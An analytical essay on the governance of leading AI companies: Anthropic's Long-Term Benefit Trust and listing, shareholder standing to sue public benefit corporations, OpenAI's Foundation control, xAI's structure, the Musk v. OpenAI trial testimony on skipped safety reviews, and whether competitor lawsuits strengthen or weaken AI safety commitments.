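Investors once had more power over this arrangement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the Trust's outside lawyers, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Fortune (June 2026) was still reporting that a supermajority of investors could end it.

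In theory, an investor could therefore have gathered enough support to abolish the Trust, installed managers who cared only about profit, and sold the shares once the price rose. A competitor could have abolished the Trust the same way to get rid of a safety policy or to cause trouble. Amazon's and Google's large holdings made the threshold look easier to reach, provided their shares counted towards it.

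The Trust's exact terms are hard to establish. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops examined the charter that applied shortly before the listing and found no way for shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required its own consent. The writer inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published four days before Anthropic's public filing, also describes the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

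In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from that filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive another special class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to dismantle the Trust now work at Anthropic, and a hostile purchase is less promising because an outsider would have to persuade both the founders and many employees.

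No official has the role at Anthropic that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had at OpenAI. Antitrust officials could block a merger with a competitor, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act if Anthropic misleads investors, but neither is responsible for protecting Anthropic's mission. A competitor therefore has no official to whom it could usefully present a higher bid, whereas Musk's lawyer could go to the attorneys general in 2025.

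Google has a different kind of leverage. It competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, supplies it with computing power and has promised it money. Zinner reported that Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the listing, leaving another $10 billion that Anthropic can request later, subject to conditions. Anthropic also owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and nearly all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers can have a say over when financing becomes available and what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Zinner cautioned that this does not mean any supplier has used these rights to apply pressure. But Anthropic needs so much computing power that a supplier's refusal could be harder to survive than a takeover bid.

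### Buying shares in order to sue

Shareholders who sue over a Delaware PBC's public purpose must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In May 2026 Anthropic was private and its investors valued it at $965 billion, so 2% was worth $19.3 billion. A competitor would also have needed to find someone willing and allowed to sell. Anthropic completed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed that day at $88.91, a price at which anyone with a brokerage account could reach the $2 million threshold by buying about 22,500 of them.

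The $2 million rule suits a hostile plaintiff particularly well because a competitor with so small a stake loses little by damaging the company. If a lawsuit reduced the value of a $1.5 trillion company by $1 billion, a competitor with $2 million in shares would lose about $1,300. Google, by contrast, would bear 13.4% of any fall in Anthropic's value, so it would have to capture more than that share of the loss to benefit from an attack.

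Getting the right to sue is much easier than winning. Most such lawsuits would probably be derivative, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. Delaware generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. A competitor that bought stock after a reckless product launch would be too late to challenge that launch, though it could keep the shares and challenge a later one. The competitor would also have to ask the board to act before suing, or show why asking would be pointless.

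A judge could also find a competitor unfit to represent the other shareholders. Suppose xAI bought $2 million of Anthropic stock and sued to delay a new version of Claude. Anthropic's lawyers would point out that xAI sells a competing model and would gain far more from the delay than from its shares. xAI could reply that the release was dangerous no matter who sued. Even if that were true, the judge would have reason to worry that xAI would not run the case in the other shareholders' interest.

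The competitor would then face the lenient standard judges apply to PBC directors' decisions. If Anthropic's directors received a safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway, a court would probably defer to them. The suit would have a better chance if the directors had never asked for the report. In most cases a competitor could hope for little more than publicity, some legal expense for Anthropic and, if the claim survived a motion to dismiss, access to internal documents.

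A listing also lets investors sue under federal securities law over false statements in a prospectus, with no $2 million minimum. If a company tells investors that it delays unsafe products and it does not, it can be sued over that statement. Damages depend on the investors' own losses, so a small shareholder would gain little directly, but one lawsuit can represent many others.

Traders can also bet against a listed company, as the plaintiff does in Choi and Spier's model. This was hardly practical while Anthropic was private. A competitor could now try it within the limits of market manipulation law, but a small lawsuit would be unlikely to move the share price of such a large company much.

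### OpenAI before a listing

OpenAI's main defence against a takeover is still the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint the business's directors, which a buyer of everyone else's shares would not acquire. (The Foundation's Class N shares are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares.) A bidder would have to persuade the Foundation's directors, which Musk's group failed to do in 2025. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

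Buying the 2% stake a shareholder needs to sue over OpenAI's mission would still cost about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in May 2026. Microsoft and SoftBank own enough to sue, but neither has an obvious reason to devalue its own investment. The attorneys general can intervene without owning shares, and a donor may be able to sue, as Musk did.

When Anthropic filed confidential plans to go public in June 2026, OpenAI was also expected to list, but in mid-November it was still not subject to the disclosure rules for listed companies. Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at UCLA's centre on philanthropy, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard to know how well such a company was governed because it did not have to publish much. A listing would require OpenAI to disclose more, and would lower the value of the shares needed to sue over its mission from $17 billion to $2 million.

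A plaintiff might have a stronger case against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The plaintiff would still have to show that the release conflicted with the mission, and OpenAI could answer that getting useful AI to people quickly is part of the mission.

The more serious opening would come if investors disliked the Foundation's control. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune in June that if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. He was only guessing, and OpenAI had not made such a request. But a request to weaken the Foundation's powers would again raise the question of how much a charity should receive for giving up control, which was the most important question in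 February 2025.

An outside bid could then have more influence than Musk's did. At the usual control premium of 20% to 30%, which may not fit OpenAI, control of the company would be worth between $170 billion and $256 billion at the May valuation. A rival offer would at least give the attorneys general a reason to ask what the Foundation was getting in return for control. If OpenAI goes public without changing the Foundation's powers, the Foundation won't be selling control, so a rival offer would have no sale price to affect.

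### Musk, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg

xAI has much simpler defences. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with it in February 2026 and later went public. Ya Libnan reported that the listing concentrated power with Musk, who is also SpaceX's chief executive. A competitor that wanted xAI would therefore have to negotiate with him, either for the AI business or for the whole company. Shareholders could object to a bad price, but they could not sell control without him.

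Shareholders also cannot use the PBC rule to hold xAI to a public mission, such as a promise about safety, because xAI is no longer a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, within about ten weeks of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own mission. Giving up the status was legal, and it does not make his complaint about OpenAI wrong.

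SpaceX can make ordinary shareholder lawsuits difficult too. It is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to require a stake of up to 3% from anyone who sues on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion. A competitor would most likely get an opening if SpaceX tried to merge with Tesla. Musk was still encouraging speculation about such a merger in July 2026. Tesla's shareholders would normally vote on it, and Musk owns only a minority of Tesla's shares, so a competitor could try to persuade the other investors that Tesla was paying too much.

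Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, give their founders shares with ten votes each, while most investors have one vote per share or none. With such shares, a founder who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares has 100 votes against everyone else's 90. Page and Brin together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes, and Zuckerberg holds roughly three-fifths of Meta's. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes such shares as protection from shareholder pressure.

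Neither Alphabet nor Meta is a public benefit corporation, so their shareholders have no public purpose to enforce. A founder could still lose control by selling or giving away enough high-vote shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but they would not lose control by doing so, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote.

### Protection for directors who drift

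Defenses against a hostile competitor also protect a board from shareholders who think it has abandoned its mission. Anthropic's founders can outvote investors whether those investors want a reckless product or want to stop one. The Trust can resist the founders through the four directors it elects, but its trustees choose their own successors, and no outside body can replace them for doing a poor job.

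Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz worried instead that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker and the head of a health charity may supervise a company well without noticing that its safety tests are inadequate.

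Anthropic's insiders are also involved in the process meant to check them. The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives Amodei, one of the founders, an early chance to object but no veto.

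Meta's shareholders can complain but cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg. For years activists used the company's annual meetings to raise concerns about children's safety, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, Ya Libnan reported. A board more exposed to shareholders might not have acted sooner, since many investors were also happy with Meta's profits, but Zuckerberg's votes meant this was never tested.

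The $2 million rule is therefore also useful to people who aren't competitors. A hundred Anthropic shareholders with $20,000 each could sue together over a decision they believed had betrayed its mission. They would face the same lenient standard as xAI and have much less money for lawyers, but Anthropic could not accuse them of suing to promote a rival chatbot.

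## Whether these tactics help or hurt safety commitments

A competitor's takeover bids and lawsuits might help enforce an AI company's safety commitments, which are promises or rules that bind the company to put safety ahead of profit or speed in stated circumstances. Small shareholders who want to hold Anthropic to its mission, for example, may lack the money to sue. A competitor can afford to, though it may not care about the mission. But these tactics might also give companies a reason to weaken their commitments.

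### Who can afford to enforce a promise

Taking a company like OpenAI to trial is very expensive. Musk's side hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofit boards should behave. Piedmont Exedra reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified. Stuart Russell, Musk's AI expert, charged $5,000 an hour, roughly $250,000 in all (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Few campaign groups could spend over half a million dollars on two witnesses. An attorney general could, but California's also has to supervise more than 100,000 registered charities.

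A competitor also has a reason to persist. Musk continued his lawsuit for more than a year after California's attorney general refused to let him sue on the state's behalf, and xAI stood to gain if he won.

A competitor will enforce the promises that most burden its target, but these may not be the ones that matter most for safety. Musk sued over OpenAI's nonprofit status and its openness, and winning would not have required OpenAI to test its models more thoroughly. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* pointed out that warnings about the industry's incentives could not show that OpenAI had broken the law.

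Musk did not seem to know much about OpenAI's safety work either. Asked about its safety protocols, he said a company seeking profit could not be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer mentioned a "safety card", an informal name for the document describing a model's limits and test results, Musk asked why it would be a card (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). He may only have been mocking the term, since xAI publishes similar documents and calls them model cards.

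### The briefs from Encode and twelve former employees

Encode, a campaign group with no competing product, also tried to use Musk's lawsuit to protect OpenAI's mission. On 27 December 2024 it asked to file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported Musk's request to stop the restructuring, but not his requests about investors in competitors, which would mainly have helped xAI.

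Encode argued that the restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal duty to the public, because directors of a public benefit corporation may balance the mission against profit. The restructuring also replaced the capped-profit structure, which Altman said in an October 2022 text message "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Investors have held ordinary shares since October 2025, so the board has presumably lost that power, even though the nonprofit kept control.

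The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, backed Encode. Hinton said that letting OpenAI break its promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message" to others. Russell said the nonprofit was giving up "its own reason for existing", according to Encode (2024).

Encode also argued that control of such an important technology should not be for sale at any price. This is a good reply to the claim that high bids protect a charity. A high bid makes taking control from a charity more expensive, and investors who would pay $30 billion might give up at $97.4 billion. But if price is the only obstacle, a rich enough buyer can still take control, and that buyer could be a careless competitor. A rule against selling control would stop both insiders and outsiders from buying it.

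On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed a motion for twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to be heard in the case. One of them called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

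Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief on 1 May. She said it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions before her at that stage. Musk's lawsuit therefore gave the former employees publicity but no formal role. They had more success outside court, because the attorneys general could consider their evidence without deciding whether it fitted one of Musk's claims.

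### What the trial revealed about safety at OpenAI

A lawsuit can make people answer questions that a company would rather avoid. The most specific safety disclosure came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Futurism's *Under Oath*).

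Musk's lawyer asked Schizer about what appears to be the same incident, naming the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's side would prove the facts, and the jury never decided whether it had.

Other witnesses described a board that struggled to oversee the company:

- Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".
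- Zilis said the board had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).
- Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety, said OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience of safety.

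This testimony is relevant to the safety terms that OpenAI accepted in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, but only if it knows of a reason to. If Altman misled his chief technology officer about a safety review, the committee has good reason to check what managers tell it.

However, much of this was already known. OpenAI's closure of the two safety teams was public knowledge in 2024, and another former director, Helen Toner, said that year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The press had also described the disputed safety review before the trial. The lawsuit added sworn testimony from named witnesses, whom OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine.

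Some of the witnesses also had interests of their own. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. But Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him, which makes her criticism more believable.

Disclosure can also expose the plaintiff's own safety record. Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

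### Who gets ahead during a delay

A competitor benefits if its target loses six months, whether to testing its models or to waiting for a court ruling. Some people who worry about AI would welcome either delay because it leaves more time for safety research, but it would not slow down other companies.

Suppose a careful company's next model has a 1% risk of causing a serious accident, and a careless competitor's has a 3% risk. If the careful company has an 80% chance of releasing first, the average risk from the first release is 1.4%. A lawsuit that lowers this chance to 50% raises the average risk to 2%. If the careful company uses the delay to cut its model's risk to 0.2%, the average is 1.6%, still above the original 1.4%. If the lawsuit delayed the careless company instead, the average risk would fall.

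These figures are invented, and they matter only if being first is important. Russell testified that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. If he is right, anyone judging an attack's effect on safety has to ask whether the attacker is more careful than its target.

The best available comparison for Musk's attack on OpenAI comes from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

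| Area | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | C | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D |
| Overall | C | F |

OpenAI scored 2.28 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and xAI scored 0.65. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI had published thresholds for dangerous abilities but had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. The reviewers also cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

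xAI was getting worse, at least by this measure. It had a D and a score of 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which placed it fourth of eight companies. Six months later it was seventh of nine.

xAI's low grade partly reflects how little it discloses, since it did not answer the institute's survey. Two of the seven reviewers were also connected with Musk's lawsuit. Russell was Musk's paid expert, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode. Any bias from those connections would probably hurt OpenAI more than xAI. Musk also gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so it is not obviously hostile to him.

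Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. His public support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed, is some evidence that his concern is sincere. But reviewers noted a gap between Musk's statements and xAI's conduct.

xAI's safety record weakens the argument that slowing OpenAI would have made AI safer. OpenAI's record is mediocre, but xAI had a much worse one and was among the companies most likely to benefit from a delay. This does not refute Musk's claims against OpenAI, since a careless company can still be right that its competitor broke a promise.

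### Vaguer promises

A company that is sued over its promises may decide to make vaguer ones. If an AI company promised not to release any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a competitor could point to a failed test and sue. A promise only to "take biological risks seriously" would give the competitor much less to use. Musk's case would give a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer promise, because the judge dismissed his claim that OpenAI had made an express contract.

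The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that these voluntary rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

Fear of lawsuits is probably not the main reason all four companies retreated from their commitments, since Musk sued only one of them over its founding promises. Some of the companies made their commitments depend on what competitors did, which suggests that they were more afraid of falling behind. One reviewer complained that such terms let a company apply its rules less strictly if its competitors have no similar rules.

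Litigation can also make promises more precise. After Musk's experience, a large donor to an AI charity has strong reason to ask for a written agreement. OpenAI accepted detailed safety terms from two attorneys general while Musk was suing it. Companies may write vaguer promises when left to draft their own, but an official who can delay a restructuring can insist on clear ones.

### Suspicion of independent critics

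When a competitor attacks a company over safety, other critics can look like the competitor's allies. Encode anticipated this and told the court that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for its brief. OpenAI still subpoenaed Encode, along with other critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

Even unfounded suspicion harms a small group, because the group has to spend time denying a connection, and journalists or legislators may give its evidence less weight.

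Critics can protect themselves by keeping their distance from the competitor, as former employees did when they wrote directly to the attorneys general. That would be harder at a company that no charity regulator supervises, where the competitor's lawsuit might be the only place to object.

### Cooperation between enemies

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The promise was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety precautions, and it depends on goodwill between competitors. Encode asked how a for-profit company could legally keep it. OpenAI might be able to under the 2025 terms, because its directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

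OpenAI is unlikely to help Musk. Altman testified that "Mr. Musk did try to kill it", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Two days before the trial, after settlement talks with Brockman failed, Musk texted him that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America".

Yet the lawsuit has probably done little to weaken this promise. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's evidence, xAI would not count as safety-conscious, so OpenAI would have no duty to assist it even if the two companies were on good terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are more likely to qualify, and neither has sued OpenAI over its governance. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI decides who qualifies. A board that has spent years fighting a competitor in court may find it hard to judge that competitor fairly.

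Litigation could do more damage to an agreement that every leading company has to join. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that each wanted others to stop at the same time, on terms outsiders could verify. None had said what would trigger a pause or who would settle disputes.

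One company that refuses to join can ruin a plan for AI companies to pause together, so hostility between OpenAI and xAI matters even if the other companies cooperate. To verify a pause, companies would also have to show someone their training records. OpenAI's lawyers might object if they expected xAI to demand the same records in its next lawsuit. A company that stayed out could also sue the members under antitrust law for agreeing not to compete.

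These problems look manageable. Companies could give their records to an independent inspector under strict confidentiality rules, and governments could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. Companies can also cooperate while suing each other, as Samsung did when it kept supplying iPhone parts during its seven-year fight with Apple over smartphone patents. Hostile competitors might also be good at catching violations, since each would have a strong reason to report the others. Musk and Altman distrusted each other long before the first lawsuit, and the commercial race would make a pause hard to agree on even if nobody sued.

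### Enforcers without a competing product

Attorneys general have the clearest advantage over competitors because they have strong legal powers and do not sell AI models. In OpenAI's case, they obtained safety terms that Musk had not requested.

But their special authority over OpenAI comes from its charity, so it does not extend to Anthropic, xAI or Meta. They also depend on what a company tells them and may lack the expertise to question it. Independent audits would help. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires them, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned that it will achieve little if companies can treat audits as a formality.

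A charity could also give outsiders the right to sue. Some nonprofits have members, who may elect directors and, under California law, can sue them for breaching a charitable trust. An AI charity could choose a few universities or safety organisations as members and bar them from owning shares in any AI company, so that they wouldn't share a competitor's interest in causing delay. California judges can also order a losing defendant to pay the legal fees of someone who enforced an important public right, which would make suing less expensive for members.

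Members would be of little use if the directors they were supposed to watch could replace them at will. At OpenAI, for example, McCauley left the board within days of voting to dismiss Altman. Musk and Zilis had also left by the time they sued over self-dealing, so they had no standing. Members with long, fixed terms could still sue after a dispute had driven the dissenting directors out.

Whistleblowers know more than officials or members, since they see problems as they happen, but their protection is patchy. Of the nine companies in the institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Even these two scored at or near zero on parts of the process, such as standards for investigating a complaint. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

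California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks to the attorney general. Whistleblowers can thus alert an official who might be able to stop a release. The law would not cover every useful disclosure. For example, a skipped safety review might not count as a catastrophic risk if the model seemed harmless.

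Murati knew about the disputed safety review by late 2023, but the public did not hear her sworn account of it until Musk's trial in May 2026. If she or a colleague had reported it to Delaware's attorney general in 2024, Jennings could have questioned Altman about it before agreeing to the restructuring.
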